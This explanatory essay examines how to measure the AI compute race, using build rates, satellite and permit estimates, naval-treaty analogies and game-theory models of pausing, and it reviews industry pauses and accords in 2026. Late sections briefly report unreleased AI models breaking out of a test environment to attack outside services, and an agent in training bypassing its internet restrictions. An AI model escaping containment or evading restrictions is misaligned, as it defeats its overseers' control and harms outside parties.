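Suppose developers A, B and C have 100, 60 and 20 units of compute. Over one year A doubles its stock, while B and C triple theirs. A's build rate is 100%, but the total grows from 180 units to 440, or by 144%. A has also lost most of its lead. Since B triples every year, its lag in months is

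12 × ln(A's stock / B's stock) / ln 3,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This falls from 5.6 months to 1.2.

If A stops building instead, its build rate is zero. The total still grows by 89%, and B takes the lead after 5.6 months.

| | At the start | After a year, if A doubles | After a year, if A stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks of A, B and C | 100, 60, 20 | 200, 180, 60 | 100, 180, 60 |
| Total | 180 | 440 | 340 |
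| A's build rate | – | 100% | 0% |
| Growth of the total | – | 144% | 89% |
| A's share of the total | 56% | 45% | 29% |
| Lag of the developer in second place | 5.6 months (B) | 1.2 months (B) | No limit, unless A builds again |
| C's lag behind the leader | 17.6 months | 13.2 months | 12 months |

The leader's build rate can also be too high to measure the whole race. If A triples its stock while B and C add nothing, A's build rate is 200%, but the total stock grows by only 111%.

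An observer could follow the largest stock, whoever holds it. In the case where A stops, the largest stock grows by 80%, from 100 to 180, which is much closer to the total's growth. But this measure still leaves out every developer except the one in front. In the case where A doubles, the largest stock grows by 100%, the same as A's own rate.

The growth of the total is an average of the developers' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start:

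growth of total = Σ (share × growth rate).

A's rate counts for 56% of the result in this example, but a real leader's rate counts for much less. By the median estimates, OpenAI had 28% of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. It had roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had doubled its stock over the following year while the other four tripled theirs, the five developers' combined stock would have grown by 172%. If OpenAI had stopped building, the combined stock would still have grown by 143%.

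### What a build rate leaves out

In the example, every unit of compute is working and its owner uses all of it for the race. Real capacity is harder to interpret, and the most obvious problem is the gap between announced and working capacity. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said in the Hindustan Times article that companies had cancelled some announced projects and built others much smaller than promised. Tangermann cites reports that builders were delaying or cancelling about half the data centres due to open in the United States. OpenAI's plan to spend $600 billion by 2030 is less than half of what it originally promised. A build rate based on announcements would have fallen sharply when OpenAI cut its plan, even though no working chip had gone out of service.

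Progress reports can be wrong too. Khazna, a company building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite photograph taken on 3 April showed that builders had not laid all the foundations. Later images suggest the steel was only nearing completion in August, though the Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

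Renting can change the order of the race without any construction. If B rents all of C's 20 units at the start of the example, B's lag immediately falls from 5.6 months to 2.4, while the total stays the same. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, and counting it as new construction by Anthropic would overstate how fast the industry was building.

Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on which rented machines count as its own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch AI leaves those machines out of OpenAI's total. But it includes the machines that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Choices like these can change a developer's estimate by 10% to 25%.

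A developer's total compute can grow faster than its research compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, but research had a larger share in 2024. If that share had been 65%, for example, a fourfold increase in total compute would have meant only about a threefold increase in research compute. Companies can also move chips between projects at short notice. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the company's formal process for allocating compute, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, later told one of his teams that Google had given some of the team's compute to another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

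Better algorithms let a developer advance without more chips, and AI may help developers find them faster. Epoch AI found that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If these agents speed up research, capability could grow faster while the build rate stays the same.

Finally, a developer may keep its best model inside the company. OpenAI sent its memo just after Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from full release because of cybersecurity risks. OpenAI had more gigawatts, but that could not show which company had the more capable unreleased model. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, so they only partly make up for this weakness.

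### Satellite images and permits

Seen from above, an AI data centre looks like a large warehouse with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate

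IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit.

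Product specifications suggest that such an estimate of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with. Its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure, although the analysts had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

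Analysts can make larger mistakes if they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. For Colossus 1, estimates based on Epoch AI's method ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

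Converting power into computing capacity adds another uncertainty, because satellite images do not show the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which can do as much work as 121,000 H100s. When analysts do not know which chips a site has, they infer the type from the site's opening date and what its owner was buying at the time.

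Permits help because companies usually have to declare diesel generators and gas turbines, which pollute the air. An air-quality permit may list the number and size of the backup generators, and sometimes the number of buildings planned. But the generators may supply less than the site's full power, and companies change their plans. They may also ignore a permit. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had permission for 15 temporary ones. The company began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

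Combining several kinds of evidence is safest. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Few sites have this much evidence. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, and many smaller ones are missing. Even when analysts know a site's exact capacity, the contract that determines who uses it is often secret.

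### Chip shipments and company accounts

Chip shipment data cover the whole world, including data centers that nobody has identified. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. Shipment data show how fast the industry is adding compute, but not when the chips start working. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install its chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

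Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* works out who bought the chips from sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, but it does not show who rents them. Nvidia's annual filing describes an unnamed renter, "one AI research and deployment company" (very likely OpenAI), as a meaningful source of revenue through Nvidia's cloud customers.

Spending on cloud services provides another estimate. An average price per chip-hour converts annual spending into a number of chips:

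chips = annual spending / (price per hour × 8,760 hours).

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was probably spending about $3.6 billion a year. That would be enough to rent about 209,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 per hour each, with a 90% range from 145,000 to 298,000. The price is uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and some chips cost less than Nvidia's.

For OpenAI, we can compare an estimate that converts its disclosed gigawatts into H100-equivalents with one based on its reported spending on cloud services.

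| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2-fold |

The methods nearly agree on how much compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but they give build rates of about 350% and 220%. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because the spending method requires guessing how payments were spread over the year. Even so, the difference shows that analysts can know a developer's stock of compute fairly well and still be unsure of its build rate.

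A build rate compares two estimates, each with its own error. Suppose a developer's stock of compute has doubled and each estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the errors go in opposite directions, the measured growth could be as low as 2% or as high as 292%. If both estimates are too high or too low by the same factor, the error cancels. Using the same method every year therefore matters more for a build rate than for a single estimate.

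Anthropic's build rate is less certain because Epoch AI changed how it estimated the company's stock of compute. It based its estimate for the end of 2024 on Anthropic's spending, and its estimate for the end of 2025 mainly on OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's power. The two estimates imply that the stock grew 5.7-fold, but part of that growth may come from the change of method, since spending suggested a smaller stock in 2025 than power did.

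Chinese developers are harder to compare. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The latest twelve months of data that Epoch AI could use ended in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.ai. When spending is growing quickly, that three-month difference makes MiniMax look larger relative to Z.ai.

### Other measures of the race

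Different measures answer different questions. The table gives a recent value for each where one is available.

| Measure | Question it answers | Recent value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's build rate | How fast is the best-equipped developer expanding? | 3.2-fold to 4.5-fold in 2025 (OpenAI) | Leaves out everyone else |
| Total stock | How fast is the world's AI compute growing? | About threefold in 2025 | Includes chips that nobody uses for frontier AI |
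| Leader's share | Is compute becoming concentrated in one developer? | 10–15% of operating compute at the end of 2025 (OpenAI) | Combines the errors in two estimates |
| Lag of the second and third | How long could the leader pause before losing its lead? | About one month and three months at the end of 2025 | Depends on how fast the laggards will build |
| Growth of research compute | How fast is the effort to advance the frontier growing? | No reliable figure for most developers | Companies rarely publish it |

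The total stock of AI compute is the best measure of demand for chips and electricity, and it is less sensitive to a change of leader than the leader's build rate is. The world's quarterly additions of AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, but their growth slowed sharply afterward, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's build rate did not show this slowdown. But the total stock is a poor measure of rivalry, because it would be the same whether one developer controlled all the chips or twenty shared them.

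If the leader's share of the total is constant, its build rate equals the growth rate of the total and can be used to measure it. OpenAI's share of the world's compute increased during 2025, so its build rate was higher than the world's. In the three-developer example, A's share falls even though A doubles its stock, because the others are building faster.

Lag is more useful for judging how much time a leader has for safety tests. If every developer's stock of compute grew fourfold a year, the median estimates for the end of 2025 would put Google DeepMind 0.8 months behind OpenAI, Anthropic 3.3 months, Meta 4.8 and SpaceXAI 9. These are lags in compute, not capability, and Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Judging by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing such small gaps could also make developers less careful.

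Of these measures, research compute is the closest to what drives capability, but outsiders know the least about it. Even Epoch AI, which estimates the total compute that leading developers use, says its error ranges involve "some guesswork". An observer limited to two figures should probably choose the total stock and the lag of the second-placed developer. In the example, these would show both the growth and the narrowing lead that A's build rate does not show.

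### Britain's naval standards

Before the First World War, Britain's rate of building warships was a reasonable measure of a race among several countries, because Britain decided how much to build based on its rivals' fleets. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 paid for 70 ships, including ten battleships. Along with it, the government adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia.

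If Britain kept exactly to this standard, the British, French and Russian fleets together were always twice the size of Britain's own, so when the British fleet grew by 10%, the total did too. France and Russia kept building despite the standard, and Britain began another large programme within five years.

The standard became less useful as the rivals changed, because the next two largest navies no longer belonged to Britain's two most likely enemies. Germany began a major expansion of its fleet in 1898, while Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The United States was also building a large navy, but few people in London expected to fight it.

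The unit of measurement also changed. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship faster and more heavily armed than any before it. Older battleships lost much of their value, and navies began to compare numbers of dreadnoughts instead. Britain had thus reduced the value of its own large lead in older ships, much as a developer reduces the value of its existing lead when it finds a better algorithm and its rivals copy it.

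Misjudging a rival's build rate could also speed up the race. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was ordering guns and armour early to build ships faster than its published programme. Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year. By 1912 Germany had fewer dreadnoughts ready than the Admiralty had feared.

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced a new standard. Britain would have 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany, and would build two for every ship that Germany added to its existing programme. At the 60% margin, if Germany's fleet grew from 10 dreadnoughts to 15, Britain's had to grow from 16 to 24, so both would grow by 50%. The British build rate now measured the race with Germany, but no longer reflected building by France, Russia or the United States.

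Churchill also offered Germany a building holiday. If Germany skipped a year's ships, Britain would do the same, so Germany would prevent Britain from building five ships by giving up three. He repeated the offer in 1913, and Germany refused. A holiday would have preserved Britain's lead and left German shipyards short of work, and German law already set out the building programme. The two countries also couldn't commit other navies to the pause, so those navies could have kept building.

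### The Washington ratios

After the war, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five countries' fleets relative to each other. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. With a few exceptions, the five also agreed not to build new capital ships for ten years.

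Countries had measured the weight of their ships in different ways, so the treaty defined a common measure, standard displacement, as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Once the fleets had reached their limits, anyone who knew the size of one could work out the others from the ratios. Britain's 525,000 tons implied a total of 1,715,000 tons for all the fleets.

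This worked only for the ships the ratios covered. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. The navies started building cruisers up to the maximum size, and some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded it. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In 1930 those two countries and Japan signed another treaty, in London, that limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington system, which ended two years later. Someone who counted only British battleships in the late 1920s would have thought the naval race had almost stopped.

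A leader's build rate therefore tracks a race only while something ties it to what rivals build, and only for what that tie covers. AI developers have no public rule like Churchill's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. If OpenAI had been keeping a fixed margin over Anthropic, their spending would have grown at about the same rate.

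An agreement could create such a tie by limiting each country or developer to a fixed number of gigawatts, but developers would then have more reason to compete on whatever it left out, such as chip efficiency. The computing power per gigawatt of the largest AI data centre has grown by about 40% a year. If that continued and developers kept replacing their old chips, their computing power could grow at the same rate without any extra gigawatts.

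## Can a leader slow the race by slowing itself?

Churchill's naval holiday would have begun only if Germany stopped building too. A leading AI developer could instead slow down first, let its rivals catch up, and hope that they then become more careful as well. Whether this works depends on what the rivals do next and how soon the leader can find out.

### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that compete for profits and would both lose everything in a disaster. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

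There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *A₁* and a rival with capability *A₂* earns profits at the rate

*e*^(*αA₁* − *βA₂*).

Here *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together.

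The hazard may grow as racing firms pull further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would cost the firms as much as the one they would face if both raced forever from the threshold. They compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

The lower cutoff is each firm's net loss if both slow from full speed to *g*. Each loses some of its own progress but benefits from its rival's slower progress. The upper cutoff is a firm's loss if it slows alone and gets no such benefit.

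- **Below the lower cutoff**, racing is an equilibrium. The firms cannot keep to the safety threshold forever, because either would gain by racing ahead.
- **Between the cutoffs**, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above the upper cutoff**, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Under the pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up with the leader. Meanwhile, the leader advances at the rate the safety threshold rises, or pauses if it is already above the threshold. Once the two firms are level, both keep pace with safety. But if safety is too far behind, the leader would have to wait too long, so it races forever instead. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain if it starts before the frontier is far ahead of safety.

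### What a leader gains or loses by slowing

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and both firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's expected profit as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. The racing and slowing figures at a hazard of 0.9 are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the others follow from their formulas.

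| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, rival catches up, both race | Leader slows, rival catches up, both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of 1.5%. If the rival holds back after catching up, the leader gains 7%. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will hold back.

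A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. If the lead were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the rival would need five times as long to catch up. Slowing would then be worth only 0.3367 to the leader even if the rival held back afterward, and the leader would do better by racing at once.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If *g* rises to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Constant racing is then no longer an equilibrium if the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. But if the hazard starts near zero and grows with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that little danger builds up.

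The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would accept pacing even when the hazard was lower.

### Hidden models

In the model so far, each firm can see its rival's progress immediately. In another version, a firm keeps each new AI system inside the company for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, and its rival learns of the system only when it is deployed. A firm that races secretly can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts.

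Between the cutoffs, the firms pace because each expects the other to start racing if it discovers cheating. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains before the other responds. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.9 allows pacing only if cheating is discovered within 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a firm at full speed needs to raise its capability by 1. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however quickly cheating is discovered, and above the upper one it can survive any delay.

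Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals learn about a company's internal progress. They mention METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. If rivals learned about this progress before deployment, racing in secret would be less of an advantage.

This version assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. But in July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Outside evaluators may therefore need to detect danger as well as cheating.

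The theorem covers only two firms, so any extension to three is an inference. A leader with two rivals would probably need both to hold back. If the rivals decided independently and the payoffs in the example stayed the same, each would have to be at least 41% likely to hold back, compared with 17% for a single rival. One secretive firm could also make pacing too risky for the other two. But a firm that broke an understanding among three would provoke two rivals instead of one, which might deter it more.

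### One careful lab among several

Gan models a race among three labs. In the starting case, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and calculates how the other two respond. The table compares the result with that of a rule holding all three labs to the same lower share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit |
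|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained lab's own models becoming less dangerous. In the first row, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 61% even if the rivals did not respond at all, and their slowing lowers it by only four more percentage points, to 57%.

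Slowing down hurts the restrained lab and mainly benefits its rivals. Under Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 1% in the first row. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Each lab would therefore prefer that another slow down first. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

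Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one lab drops back, each of the others gains more chances of winning from a given head start, which is a reason to hurry. But each also has a larger expected payoff to lose in a catastrophe. If all *N* labs start out equal and one slows slightly, the second effect is stronger when

*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *Π* is the prize and *B* is what a lab is worth without it.

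With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the other lab slows too, whatever the size of the prize. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than 3 times *B*. The threshold rises to 8 times *B* with four labs and 15 times with five. With more than two labs, one lab's restraint can therefore make the others speed up unless the prize is very large.

Gan's main case has three labs and a prize of exactly 3*B*, so a small reduction in one lab's speed does not change its rivals' speed, and only a large one makes them slow down. With four labs and the same prize, a small reduction would give the other three a reason to speed up, although in Gan's scenario they are already racing as fast as they can.

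These labs are equal and don't learn from each other. A real leader may have more influence, because its rivals would have less to copy if it stopped making discoveries.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that none raced. If that is right, a leader cannot persuade its rivals to slow down by slowing down itself.

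Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find that the description fits only some races. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

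(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, accelerating alone adds 16 to a country's expected reward. A cost of 10 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so restraint by both is an equilibrium. Acceleration by both is also an equilibrium, because a country bears the cost anyway if its rival accelerates, so it may as well compete.

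Cooperation also depends on how close AGI is. Suppose the cost is 10 and each country chooses one speed and keeps it until someone reaches AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, restraint is an equilibrium as long as normal development yields at least 0.67 more per period before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must yield at least 6 more. Waiting to negotiate until AGI is near could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

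*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion from the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If winning is worth *W*, a loss of control costs *D*, and nothing happens when both sides pause, then building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below

*W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above that threshold, the race is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

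Suppose winning is worth 100, losing to a rival is worth −100, losing control is worth −900, and the chance of losing control is 20%. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If both build, each expects −180. A side that builds alone expects −100, and one that pauses alone expects −260. A side should pause if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. Verification helps by providing that confidence, without either side having to punish the other for building.

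The two sides may disagree about which game they are playing. A government that put the chance of losing control at 5% would expect to gain 50 by building alone, so it would build even if it were certain its rival would stop. A reader commenting on the essay also points out that an individual leader might value winning very highly, for example because superintelligence could cure ageing in time to save their life.

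*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when it is not in their interest, so the race itself is not proof that racing benefits them, though people sometimes cite it as such. Similarly, the fact that several cities are pulling wooden horses through their gates does not show what is inside the horses. The argument leaves open whether racing is a mistake, but it removes one excuse for not trying to negotiate.

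Fudenberg and Koh's model helps explain the disagreement. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma, though the public may be worse off. Between the cutoffs, the race resembles a stag hunt as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. If they can hide their models for too long, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer pacing but neither can rely on the other to do it. Better monitoring can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

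### Whether the United States can slow down alone

A government could slow all the developers in its country at once, which would remove the problem of domestic rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that the United States could do this without waiting for China. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers would have no improved American models to learn from and fewer new American algorithms to use. If they came too close, the United States could speed up again.

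These estimates imply that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two thirds of its usual speed. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers make half of their progress independently. If American developers stopped, their rivals would draw level after

6 months / 0.5 = 12 months.

If American developers instead worked at half speed, Chinese developers would work at three quarters of their normal speed and catch up after 24 months. By then, the American frontier would again be 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Slowing gradually does not lengthen the total delay, but it lets a government choose when to use that delay. The AI Futures Project would use most of it after AI can fully automate software engineering, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

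In Gan's scenario, the best common rule that delays three labs by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is better than one lab almost stopping its research, but a longer common slowdown would lower the chance to 6%.

The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to slow American developers:

- The government could stop capability research for a time by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers.
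- It could require them to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
- It could allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- It could limit each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, to about 1% a month.

The last option targets danger most directly, but it depends on assessors who can measure that danger and resist pressure from companies and politicians. The people who proposed it also disagree about whether the United States should slow down sharply now or wait until AI can do more of its own research.

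*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that an American slowdown might be enough to slow AI development worldwide. If Chinese developers mostly follow public American models, they cannot take the lead just because those models improve more slowly. The author calls this speculation and notes that Chinese researchers have invented methods that American developers now use.

The essay also includes a scenario in which American companies slow their public releases but keep advancing internally. This would help them keep their lead, but it would not reduce the danger from the internal models. It would also lengthen the delay that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

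IFP wants the United States to extend its lead first, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and measures against distillation. But the less Chinese developers can take from American models, the less an American slowdown will hold them back. If such measures lengthened the lead from six months to nine but Chinese developers then made three quarters of their progress independently, they would still catch up after 12 months.

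The AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a hostile state, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead when a lead matters most. But the project expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

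### What developers slowed in 2026

A developer can slow its building, its training or its releases, and each affects rivals differently. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI did not show similar restraint, and shortly afterwards it sent investors its memo about its lead in compute.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

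Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But Anthropic had reported security incidents of its own, so these steps are weak evidence that it was following OpenAI's example. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

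OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

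Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by November Artificial Analysis's rankings included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The rivals had probably trained some of these models before OpenAI's pause began, so the releases do not prove that they ignored it. The amount of compute they used for research in the following weeks would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish it.

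Developers kept building data centres through all of these steps. In the third quarter, when most of the pauses took place, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over 80% more on buildings and equipment than a year earlier. Developers had signed many of their contracts long before, and they can use chips that are not training models to serve customers. A leader that pauses training but keeps building will have more compute when it resumes, so its rivals may expect it to catch up quickly and see little reason to slow down.

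### The letter, the essay and the accord

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The letter did not commit any company to slow its building, training or releases.

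IFP criticises the word "pacing" as vague. It suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could be most dangerous and setting limits on them in advance. A company that crossed a limit would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers or safety work. AI could still improve much faster under such a system than it does today, so supporters of pacing may disagree on how fast is too fast.

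Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. OpenAI also argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments, not any single lab or company, should decide the pace of AI. This is what one would expect from a company that wants a common rule, but supporting such a rule commits the company to little until somebody proposes one with definite limits.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and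 their profits.

Here, one developer moved first on openness rather than speed, and a rival promised to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness can make pacing possible if the danger is high enough, but it does not slow anyone by itself. The evaluators would also have to tell rivals something about a company's unreleased models. If they reported only to that company, its rivals would still have to guess.

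Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It does not require the companies to publish the audits, so rivals may learn little from them.

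Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. The accord could still reduce danger by improving safety work. But if the audits made safety research more productive, racing labs would go faster and lose 26% to 34% of the benefit. Turning the accord into law would make its controls binding but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.
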